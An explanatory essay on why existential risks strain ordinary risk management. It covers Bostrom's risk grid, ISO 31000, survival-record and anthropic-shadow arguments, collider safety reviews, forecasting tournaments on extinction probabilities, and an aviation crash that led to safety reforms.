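# Existential risks and the limits of ordinary risk management

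## What ordinary risk management does, and what makes existential risks different

An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The usual examples are a very large asteroid impact, an all-out nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, and the misuse or failure of some powerful future technology. Risk management is an older, more everyday practice that firms, governments and households use to decide which dangers deserve attention, how much to spend on them, and what to change after something goes wrong.

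The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) claimed in *Existential Risks* that existential risks have "a cluster of features that make ordinary risk management ineffective". Whether he was right matters a good deal, because ordinary risk management is most of what governments have. Judging the claim requires knowing what counts as an existential risk and what the ordinary methods are.

### Bostrom's grid

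Bostrom describes the size of a risk by its scope (how many people are at risk), its intensity (how badly each of them would be affected) and its probability (the best current subjective estimate of how likely the outcome is). He then sorts risks in a grid by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and intensity, which can be endurable or terminal. An endurable outcome may be dreadful, but people can recover from it or find ways of coping. A terminal outcome kills them, or permanently cripples them so severely that they lose most of their chance of the life they aspire to. Bostrom gives an example for five of the six cells and puts an X in the cell for global, terminal risks.

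| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risks) |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |

The X marks risks that threaten to annihilate intelligent life of earthly origin or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

A terminal outcome does not have to be lethal. A life sentence in prison, for example, is terminal for the prisoner. The same event can also belong in two cells at once, depending on whose fate is in question. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover, but terminal for many of the people it persecuted. Similarly, Bostrom says that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential disaster, though it might be terminal for the cities under attack. He adds that "endurable" does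 not mean acceptable.

Bostrom's account of probability is also subjective, which affects what counts as an existential risk. He considers the first detonation of an atomic bomb, in 1945, to be the first man-made existential risk because some people at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but on his account it was still a risk, since people have to base decisions on what they know when they make them. Humanity can therefore run an existential risk and suffer no damage.

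Later authors have restated the definition. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) extended the scope axis over time, up to "pan-generational" risks, which affect all or almost all future generations, and renamed the worst intensity "crushing". Under this definition, an existential risk is at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in intensity. The definition also refers to *premature* extinction and the potential for *desirable* development. Bostrom accepts that this makes the concept partly a matter of values, because someone has to judge which futures are desirable. Extinction is only one of his four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity stagnates permanently, reaches its full technological capability in a dismally flawed form, or reaches it in a good state but later ruins its prospects.

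In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) sorts the outcomes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. In his view, all three permanently destroy humanity's potential. Philosophers still argue over the details. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys the possible definitions and asks, among other things, whether lost potential or lost expected value is the better measure. The dispute matters less for risk management than it might seem to, because Bostrom and Ord agree that what makes these risks hard to manage is that nobody can repair the damage afterwards.

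That feature also separates existential risks from global catastrophic risks, which threaten very great worldwide harm but from which humanity might still recover. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, quote the common description of global catastrophic risks as disasters that could "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", and describe existential risks as an extreme offshoot of these. A world war with conventional weapons would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A nuclear war that killed most people is harder to classify, because it would depend on whether the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom does not claim to know whether they could, because the effects on the climate are uncertain and humans back in stone-age conditions may or may not be hardier than other species.

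### The ordinary cycle

ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), is a convenient statement of the ordinary method. ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards bodies, offers it as guidelines to any organisation for "managing any type of risk". It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The standard's wording may change, as ISO opened a committee ballot on a revised draft in January 2026.

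An organisation that follows the method first identifies what might help or hinder it in reaching its objectives. It then estimates how likely each risk is and what its consequences would be, a step ISO calls analysis. Next it evaluates the results against criteria it has set, such as how much risk it is willing to bear. It may then decide to do nothing more.

If the risk is too high, the organisation treats it. It can avoid the risk by not starting an activity or by giving it up. ProtectUK, a British police guidance site, gives the example of a firm that drops a plan to hand sensitive data to a new cloud provider. The organisation can also reduce the risk by removing the source, making the event less likely or making the consequences milder. It can transfer part of the risk to somebody else through a contract or an insurance policy, or knowingly accept the risk. ISO's list is longer because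 it lists the three forms of reduction separately and adds the option of taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity.

Then the organisation monitors what happens and revises. ISO warns that even a careful treatment may fail or create new risks, so the process repeats, with each round drawing on the one before. *The Orange Book*, the British government's risk manual for public bodies, makes continual improvement "through learning and experience" a main principle. Departments are to apply lessons from earlier work to new projects and review their whole approach at least once a year.

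### A house fire, step by step

In a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh puts the annual chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300. A figure like that, he points out, makes it practical to decide how much to spend on firefighters and to price home insurance accurately. It is worth following the example through the whole cycle to see why it goes so smoothly. (The rate is Leigh's. The other numbers are invented for illustration.)

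In a region with 300,000 houses, about 1,000 might catch fire each year. If the fires are independent, chance alone will move that count by only about 30, or 3 per cent, in a typical year. The fire service therefore has a decent estimate of the annual rate after one year and an excellent one after ten. It can also see which kinds of wiring or heater are involved in disproportionately many fires.

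Someone who lives in the same house for fifty years has roughly an 85 per cent chance of never seeing a fire there, so owners can't work out the risk of fire from their own experience. They learn it from what has happened in other people's houses.

Evaluation and treatment are then mostly arithmetic. Suppose a fire always destroys the house and rebuilding costs $300,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, so a sprinkler system that halves it is worth up to $500 a year, not counting the lives it might save. The owner can also avoid some of the risk by giving up candles, and transfer the cost of the rest to an insurer. An insurer that collects $1,000 from every owner takes in $300 million and pays about $300 million to the thousand who lost their homes, adding a little to the premium to cover its expenses. Insurance works because 299 of every 300 owners still have a house and an income.

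The last step is revision. Investigators trace a fire to a faulty type of cable, and the building code changes. Many people also have a motive to act. The owner wants to keep the house, the insurer wants fewer claims, and most of the benefit of a smoke alarm goes to the household that bought it.

The cycle therefore depends on a record of many similar events, survivors who learn from them, a large pool of payers unaffected by the loss, and someone who gains enough from prevention to undertake it. ISO has little reason to spell out these conditions, because they hold for nearly every risk an organisation faces.

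Ordinary risk management routinely copes with outcomes that are terminal for only some people. When a family dies in a house fire, the neighbours and fire investigators still learn from it. In the left-hand column of Bostrom's grid, the victims themselves recover. In the lower two cells on the right they do not, but outsiders remain who can study the disaster and pay for the repairs. Only the cell marked X has neither recovering victims nor outsiders.

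Some existential disasters, however, would leave people alive. The inhabitants of a permanent dystopia might understand how it came about, but they would be unable to use that knowledge to recover.

A betting market would be a poor way to estimate the probability of human extinction. As Bostrom jokes in a footnote, "only a fool would bet on human extinction", since nobody could collect. An insurance policy against extinction would have much the same defect.

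### The four points

Bostrom supports his claim with four points, the first of which is that humanity cannot deal with existential risks by trial and error. He calls the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it, "unworkable". He asks instead for foresight about new kinds of threat and a willingness to take decisive preventive action and bear its costs. Ord agrees, because these risks "allow no second chances". Of the four points, this one bears most directly on the ISO cycle, because without trial and error the cycle loses its last step and the lessons that the earlier steps would have used. But by 2013 Bostrom was warning that few institutions can get their precautions right the first time, and that clumsy attempts might backfire. A government could use a speculative danger to excuse aggression or an oppressive security apparatus, and existential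 risk might rise as a result.

Bostrom's second point is that institutions, moral norms, social attitudes and national security policies developed in response to other risks. His examples of those risks include dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, Chernobyl, influenza and the two world wars. Such disasters happened repeatedly, and people adjusted. Nobody has ever witnessed an existential disaster to the human species, so people may find it hard to take the prospect as seriously as they should.

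Third, protection against existential risk is a global public good. It benefits every country, including those that didn't pay for it, so markets may supply too little of it. Bostrom adds that respect for national sovereignty is not a legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk, but this is a political claim that the economics of public goods does not establish.

The fourth point is that counting the welfare of future generations multiplies the harm by a further factor, whose size depends on how heavily one discounts future benefits. Unlike the others, this point identifies no fault in the method, since larger stakes alone only require a larger number in the calculation. It becomes a criticism only if the people who do the calculation habitually leave future generations out.

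Bostrom's list of where the cycle could fail is also incomplete. It omits insurance and mentions only in passing how hard it is to estimate the probability of something without precedent. Both are at least as much of a problem for ordinary risk management as the four points he chose.

### Useless, or in need of repair?

Bostrom's claim that ordinary methods are "ineffective" against existential risks could mean that they are useless and must be replaced, or only that they have gaps that need repair. His word "unworkable" suggests the stronger reading, but he also writes that humanity "cannot necessarily rely" on its existing institutions and that markets "may" undersupply protection, which fits the weaker one. He concedes a case in which an ordinary method works. The record of smaller meteor impacts on Earth helps scientists estimate the chance of one that would destroy the species. He adds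 that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

ISO's claim to cover any type of risk gives the weak reading little support, since a statement of scope does not show that the method works everywhere within that scope. Its definition of likelihood gives more support. ISO allows people to determine likelihood subjectively and express it in general terms, so the lack of a long statistical record does not by itself put a risk beyond the method. But the standard offers little guidance on assessing risks without such a record, including existential ones. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, that this can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and that combining techniques generally gives greater insight.

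Liu and colleagues make better use of the ordinary tools. They take a formula from the study of natural disasters, in which risk is the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, and apply it to existential risk. In the fire example, the hazard is the spark, the vulnerability is a timber wall, and the exposure is how much of the house the spark can reach. Nobody has the numbers to calculate this for human extinction, so the formula serves more as a checklist than as a calculation. It is still useful, because people can strengthen a weak institution or a fragile food supply without knowing which hazard will threaten it.

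Leigh takes a position between the two readings. He regards extinction as an economic category of its own, and he accepts that there is little historical record to learn from and that there would be no second attempt. But he wants to keep cost-benefit analysis, which he considers a disciplined way to account for the size of the loss. He thinks standard valuation methods already justify large spending on prevention, even for someone who gives no weight to people not yet born. If he is right, part of the problem is that governments are not using a method they already have.

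The strong reading is hard to believe when applied to the whole cycle. People can identify a danger before it has killed anyone, as the bomb-builders did when they worried about igniting the atmosphere. A government that declines to develop a dangerous technology has avoided a risk in ISO's sense, and one that deflects an asteroid has changed the likelihood of an impact. The strong reading is far more plausible for particular steps, such as learning from the disaster itself or compensating victims with money from people who were unharmed. Whether it holds for a given step depends on whether there is a substitute for what that step relies on when the risk is a house fire, such as the fire record, surviving neighbours, solvent policyholders or a self-interested owner.

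## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

House fires happen often and are recorded, so we can estimate a house's annual chance of fire at about 1 in 300. Human extinction has never happened, so any estimate of its probability has to come from other sources, such as how long humanity has already lasted, the physics of a particular hazard, or the judgement of people who have studied the danger.

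### What a clean record proves

For natural hazards, humanity's survival so far is surprisingly strong evidence about the risk of extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses fossils showing that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years to estimate which extinction rates are compatible with surviving that long.

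Suppose the chance of extinction in any year is m. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − m, the chance of surviving two is (1 − m)², and the chance of surviving 200,000 is (1 − m)^200,000. (The paper uses the continuous form, e^(−μt), which gives practically the same answers.) Unless m is very small, surviving 200,000 years would be extremely unlikely.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Risk per century | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
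|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | about 1 in 10^87 |
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | about 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | about 4 in 5 |

To turn this into an upper limit, we choose the lowest chance of survival we find believable and solve for m. Setting (1 − m)^200,000 equal to 0.1 gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 87,000, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say with modest confidence that the natural risk is below that. Setting it equal to one in a million gives roughly 1 in 14,000, and they say with near certainty that the risk is below that level.

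These statements describe how probable the survival record would be if the risk were that high. The probability that the risk is that high also depends on what one believed beforehand. Someone who initially considered yearly risks of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 100 million equally likely should end up favouring the lower figure by more than a million to one. Only someone with an extraordinarily strong prior belief in the higher figure could hold on to it.

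The argument covers natural hazards that nobody has thought of yet, unlike a list of known dangers. It also gets stronger with a longer record. Counting from the emergence of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the limit from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check the result against other evidence. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Even a high estimate of the typical extinction rate for mammals is about 1.8 per million species-years, well below the limit for modern humans. Mass extinctions are tens of millions of years apart. Supervolcanoes are a harder case, since one estimate has eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happening every 17,000 years. (The paper says that this frequency exceeds its one-in-14,000 limit, but it is slightly lower.) But most such eruptions probably fall far short of killing everyone. Archaeologists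 have found that people in South Africa did well before and after the eruption of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, the most severe of the past two million years.

The method applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Early humans survived asteroids and volcanoes, but they never faced nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so their survival is not evidence that those risks are low. The same calculation for the 81 years since 1945 rules out only high yearly risks. A yearly extinction risk of nearly 3 per cent would still have left humanity about a one-in-ten chance of surviving those years. At that rate, extinction would more likely than not occur within 25 years.

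Some hazards are partly old and partly new, such as natural diseases that can now spread by aeroplane. The survival record still helps a little with these, because it shows how much modern conditions would have to raise the risk for a given estimate to be right. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that anyone who claims natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year has to believe that modern life has multiplied the old risk at least fourteenfold.

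### The catastrophes nobody could have seen

No one could ever discover a past human extinction, because no one would be left to discover it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use that phrase for past catastrophes that would have left no observers. They argue that anyone who uses the Earth's own history to estimate the frequency of very deadly events will get too low an answer.

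A simple example is an eruption on the scale of Toba. Suppose such an eruption has a 1 in 2 chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have only a 1 in 10 chance of surviving it. Among a thousand planets like Earth, eruptions would strike 500 and wipe out the inhabitants of 450. Of the 550 planets that still had people, only 50 would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who estimated the chance of an eruption from the histories of these 550 planets would get 1 in 11, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

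In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the frequency of catastrophes in survivors' records is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). This understates the true chance by a factor that grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe out humanity. They think the problem affects estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars, to the extent that scientists rely on traces left on Earth. It barely affects estimates of the risk of a collision with a passing star, which astronomers base on observations of the stars.

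The arithmetic is correct, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it implies almost nothing for people on Earth.

In Thomas's main case, Supervolcano, each generation has one person. Before each generation there is an unknown chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with a known chance Q. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, examines the rocks and finds that eruptions came before a certain fraction of the generations so far. Should he take that fraction as his estimate of P, or should he raise it to allow for the possibility that eruptions could have ended life before he was born?

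Thomas says Jack should take the recorded eruption rate as it stands, if the record is long enough. Jack's survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. But survivors also tend to find fewer eruptions than the real rate implies, which is a reason to raise the estimate. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

They cancel exactly, which is surprising enough to check with invented numbers. Suppose people survive 1 eruption in 10, and Jack finds one eruption in eleven periods. He is undecided between a rate of 1 in 2 per period and a rate of 1 in 11.

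- At the lower rate, life had a 39 per cent chance of lasting eleven periods. At the higher rate it had a 0.14 per cent chance. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1.
- Among planets that survive, 9.9 per cent would show exactly one eruption at the lower rate, and 38.6 per cent at the higher rate. This is the anthropic shadow, and it favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1.
- Dividing 281 by 3.9 leaves odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of the lower rate.

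Suppose a coin lands heads once in eleven tosses. The chance of that result is 38.6 per cent if the coin's probability of heads is 1 in 11, and 0.54 per cent if the coin is fair, so the odds are again 72 to 1. The deadliness of the eruptions does not affect the odds, because once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, the chance that all of them spared his ancestors is the same whatever the value of P.

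Thomas argues that the 5.5 is a correct answer to a different question, because it compares a known true rate with what survivors would probably see. Jack knows what he sees and wants to infer the rate. Correcting his figure upwards accounts for the shadow but ignores the evidence about the rate that his survival provides, which Thomas describes as a form of base-rate neglect.

A defender of the anthropic shadow could object that a coin-tosser might have seen any number of heads, whereas Jack could never have seen a fatal eruption. Thomas replies by adding Jill, who studies the Earth from Mars, where there are no eruptions. She could have found the Earth dead, but she finds it alive, with the same geological record that Jack has. Nobody would tell Jill to correct for a shadow. Her evidence differs from Jack's only in who each of them is, and it is hard to see why that difference should be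 evidence about volcanoes.

An earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, similarly argues that survivors can learn from having survived, using Russian roulette as an example. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. If he survives the first round, he probably has the safer gun and should keep it for the second. Players who keep their gun have about a 1 in 2 chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for players who switch.

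The same essay finds that the shadow can return, but only if there are a great many inhabited planets and people reason as though they were a random sample of only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. It's not clear what "the same point" would mean for aliens. Thomas's argument also relies on a philosophical premise, about when people should match their beliefs to the known chances. He acknowledges that this premise is controversial, but it is much less strange than the assumption about random sampling.

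The dispute matters very little for the 200,000-year limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for the shadow by modelling the possibility that humans need a long time to become capable of studying their own past. If that ability arises by a single chance step, the correction changes their limits by less than a factor of two. The record becomes worthless as evidence only if the ability takes a nearly fixed time to develop, close to the full 200,000 years, which they consider implausible. Thomas thinks the limits need no correction.

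Ćirković and colleagues are right that the inhabitants of surviving planets will, on average, see fewer disasters than planets suffer, so the Earth's history is a poor guide to how safe other planets are. A rate of zero is also usually an underestimate for an event that has never occurred, though the same is true of the chance of heads for a coin that has landed tails a thousand times. But the advice to have no confidence in the historical record goes too far. People on Earth can use it much like any other record, provided the hazard has existed long enough to have one.

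### Working it out in advance

A machine that has never run has no safety record from which to estimate its risk. Physicists have twice had to decide whether one of their experiments might destroy the world, and both times they tried to calculate the answer.

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released might fuse more nitrogen, and so on until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe and others on the bomb project worked through the problem and concluded it wouldn't happen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first test.

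They compared the rate at which burning air gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy by radiation, because the fire can spread only if the gain is faster. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts very readily, and found that the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, to a factor of only about 1.6 at the worst point, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. Even so, they recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

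This is a substitute for a fire record. The physicists could study the reactions on a small scale, choose pessimistic values for whatever they didn't know, and see whether the disaster was still impossible. Bridge engineers do something similar when they calculate the strength of a design that no one has built. But engineers have also seen bridges fall and corrected their methods.

A later bomb test shows how wrong such a calculation can go. In 1954, Los Alamos designers expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) traces the error to a model that left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers were experts in a hard science, knew that the stakes were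 high, and worked for the laboratory that had written up the atmosphere calculation.

The question arose again with particle colliders. Critics feared that collisions at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, near New York, or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, might cause one of three disasters. The collisions might create a bubble of empty space in a lower energy state, which would expand at the speed of light. They might also produce a clump of "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself on contact, or a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

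Cosmic rays provided the main reassurance that particle colliders are safe. These fast particles from space have been striking the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon has survived. The argument has a gap, however, because anything a cosmic ray creates in the Moon would fly off at great speed, whereas a head-on collision in a collider might leave something dangerous nearly still.

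Reviewers of RHIC closed this gap by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strange matter that formed there, new stars would absorb it, and astronomers would notice the resulting explosions. The reviewers used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that the chance of disaster was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and his co-authors count about 30 steps in this calculation.

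### The chance that the argument is wrong

What should a reader believe after finishing a careful report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion? Ord and colleagues answer that one in a billion is the probability *if the argument in the report is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The report supplies only that number, and the reader has to supply the rest.

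Suppose the argument looks so strong that the chance of a serious flaw is only 1 in 1,000, and that even with such a flaw, the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first half of the formula comes to just under one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the scientists' estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the total, while halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it.

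This report calls this kind of doubt model uncertainty. It makes little difference to ordinary risks, where it might change an estimate from 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent. The fire service also finds out within a year or two if its model is wrong, because the number of houses that burn down doesn't match the model's prediction.

To judge whether 1 in 1,000 is a fair guess for the chance of a serious flaw, Ord and colleagues look at how often scientists get things wrong. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly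 in rounding or copying. These are loose comparisons, since a collider review gets far more attention than the average medical paper. But if each of the 30 steps in the RHIC calculation had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole calculation would have a 0.3 per cent chance of error, far larger than 2 in a billion.

The weaker part of the argument is the other number, the probability of catastrophe if the safety case is flawed. Setting it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand lowers the total in the example from one in a million to two in a billion, which would make the report nearly right. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to use, but they think this ignorance counts against the experimenters. At a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, and with a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the LHC would be acceptable only if a flawed safety case implied less than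 a 0.15 per cent chance of destroying the Earth. They say it would be too bold to assume the chance is that low without an argument.

That puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but it can make a flaw sound more alarming than it usually is. Most mistakes in a safety case leave the world as safe as it was before. The RHIC review is a contested example. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years on the strength of that review, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its cosmic-ray argument ignored the anthropic shadow, the fact that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however dangerous the universe was. Ord and colleagues call this a demonstrated flaw. Yet when Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for it, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure.

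Moreover, if Thomas is right, it was never a flaw. He applies his reasoning to Tegmark and Bostrom's model and finds that the Earth's survival can be taken at face value as evidence that events like vacuum collapse are rare. At the usual 95 per cent level, this simple method implies that they strike a given region no more than once every 4.5 billion years on average. Tegmark and Bostrom's more elaborate method gives a weaker limit of once every 2.5 billion years. The best-known error in a collider safety review may therefore have been an error in the criticism, which would still support the general thesis that clever people make undetected mistakes.

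Ord and colleagues recommend several ways to make such estimates more reliable. Scientists can test a model on smaller, more common disasters, where any errors would be visible. Other teams can repeat the calculation, and a "red team" can try to show that the danger is real. A second argument that doesn't depend on the first is best. If two fully independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

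In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would not destroy the Earth. They first argued from several theories that any such black holes would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that the Earth would have stopped. If that was wrong too, black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The three arguments share some physics, so nobody can simply multiply their chances of failure, but together they still rule out disaster much more firmly than any one of them alone.

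No one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but no one can think of a mechanism by which it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal. This way of thinking therefore gives no reason to avoid dropping it. It might still forbid too much in cases where somebody has thought of a mechanism but nearly every expert considers it absurd. People then have to judge P(X|not A) themselves, because the formula doesn't provide its value.

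### Asking people who forecast for a living

Physicists can describe what happens when two gold nuclei collide, but no equation predicts whether governments will fight a nuclear war or someone will release an engineered virus. For hazards like these, the main alternative is to ask well-informed people for their best guess.

The most ambitious attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. They recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events such as elections and wars. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then joined mixed teams where the two groups tried to persuade each other. The organisers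 paid for good explanations as well as for accuracy. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes, they also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. These were the median forecasts for the year 2100, with the experts in each specific hazard coming from the relevant field:

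| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agree about natural hazards, for which both could draw on a long record. Their shared estimate for these hazards is about half the maximum under the two-million-year survival limit for the same period. Their estimates for human-made hazards differ by a factor of 7 to 100.

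Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Karger and colleagues found this puzzling, since rational people who exchange evidence should converge. One explanation is that the participants had little reason to trust each other's skills. The superforecasters could say that the experts had chosen their careers because they were already worried, and the experts could say that a talent for predicting elections doesn't carry over to unprecedented technology.

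The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, tried again on a smaller scale with 22 people who disagreed about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group ended with a median probability of 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12 per cent. They also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change people's minds. The best one could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, because much of the disagreement was about what would happen decades later.

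Another way to choose between the two groups' forecasts is to compare their accuracy so far. By 2025, some of the tournament's short-term questions had been resolved, and the institute compared the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Neither group was clearly more accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which then happened. Accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to forecasters' views on extinction, so the scores give little help in choosing between 1 per cent and 6 per cent.

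### Are such numbers fit for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three ways to estimate a probability: counting similar past events, deriving the answer from a well-tested theory, and relying on personal judgement. They argue that extinction by AI has no suitable class of past events and no such theory, which leaves only judgement. They see no reason for a government to impose burdens on its citizens because of an estimate that reasonable people can reject.

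Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can show skill at forecasting rare disasters. Tournaments commonly score a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome. Under that rule, someone who says 60 per cent when the right answer is 70 loses about 0.01 points on average. Someone who says 1 per cent when the right answer is 0.01 per cent loses only about 0.0001, despite being wrong by a factor of a hundred. A person could therefore become a superforecaster while being very bad at estimating the small probabilities that matter here. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

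The criticism of the scoring is hard to answer, and the tournament's results support it. Two groups of capable people still differed sixfold on extinction from any cause and a hundredfold on engineered pathogens. Anybody who treats a figure like 3 per cent as the same sort of number as Leigh's 1 in 300 has misunderstood it.

But the objection doesn't apply to the survival limit, which is based on a record, or to the collider reviews, which are based on tested physics. It applies fully to AI and somewhat less to nuclear war, where close calls provide at least some data.

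Doing without numerical estimates also lets policymakers leave their assumptions undefended. A government that takes no action against a possible catastrophe acts as though the probability were low or the remedies too expensive. Policymakers make a similar assumption if they adopt only policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. They would approve better hospitals and laboratory inspections but reject any costly measure whose only purpose was to prevent extinction, which amounts to treating the risk as negligible when judging those measures.

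If nobody can justify a figure of 3 per cent, nobody can justify one in a million either, and Ord and colleagues have shown why very low figures need the most support. How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters alike put the risk from AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens above the risk from volcanoes and asteroids, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reach the same ordering by a different method. That ordering can help a government decide which hazards to study first, but the estimates are not precise enough for a regulator to decide whether to ban a technology when one group puts the chance of disaster at 0.4 per cent and the other puts it at 3 per cent.

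## Learning from failure when the first failure may be the last

A poor estimate of a danger matters less if people can act on it, see what goes wrong and make corrections. In 1970 nobody could have calculated how safe air travel would become. Airlines flew anyway, and when aircraft crashed, investigators worked out why.

### A crash and what came of it

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington. An air traffic controller had cleared the Boeing 727 for its approach, and the pilots took this to mean they could go down to 1,800 feet straight away. That altitude was safe only on a later stretch of the route. The aircraft flew into Mount Weather, in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

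The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings within a year. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *'Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding'* (2024), the investigators faulted the crew's decision to descend but traced it to unclear procedures, which left the pilots and the controller with different ideas of who was responsible for what. The approach chart also showed the altitude limits poorly. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had known about the confusion over wording for several years.

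The FAA had started to act before the report appeared. It had ordered airlines to fit a device that warns crews when they are too close to the ground, and it had called for firm requirements on what pilots and controllers must do when a flight is cleared for this kind of approach. It also revised its procedures so that controllers would state altitude restrictions. Flight 514 was only one reason for the warning device. In a later rule, the FAA dated the requirement to 1974 and attributed it to a series of studies of similar crashes and to recommendations from the NTSB.

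The early devices measured the distance straight down, so they gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. A better version, which came on the market in 1997, compared the aircraft's satellite position with a stored map of the terrain. According to *TAWS* (2006), a report on these warning systems, two studies for the FAA found that the new version could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of the accidents analysed. The FAA made it compulsory in 2000.

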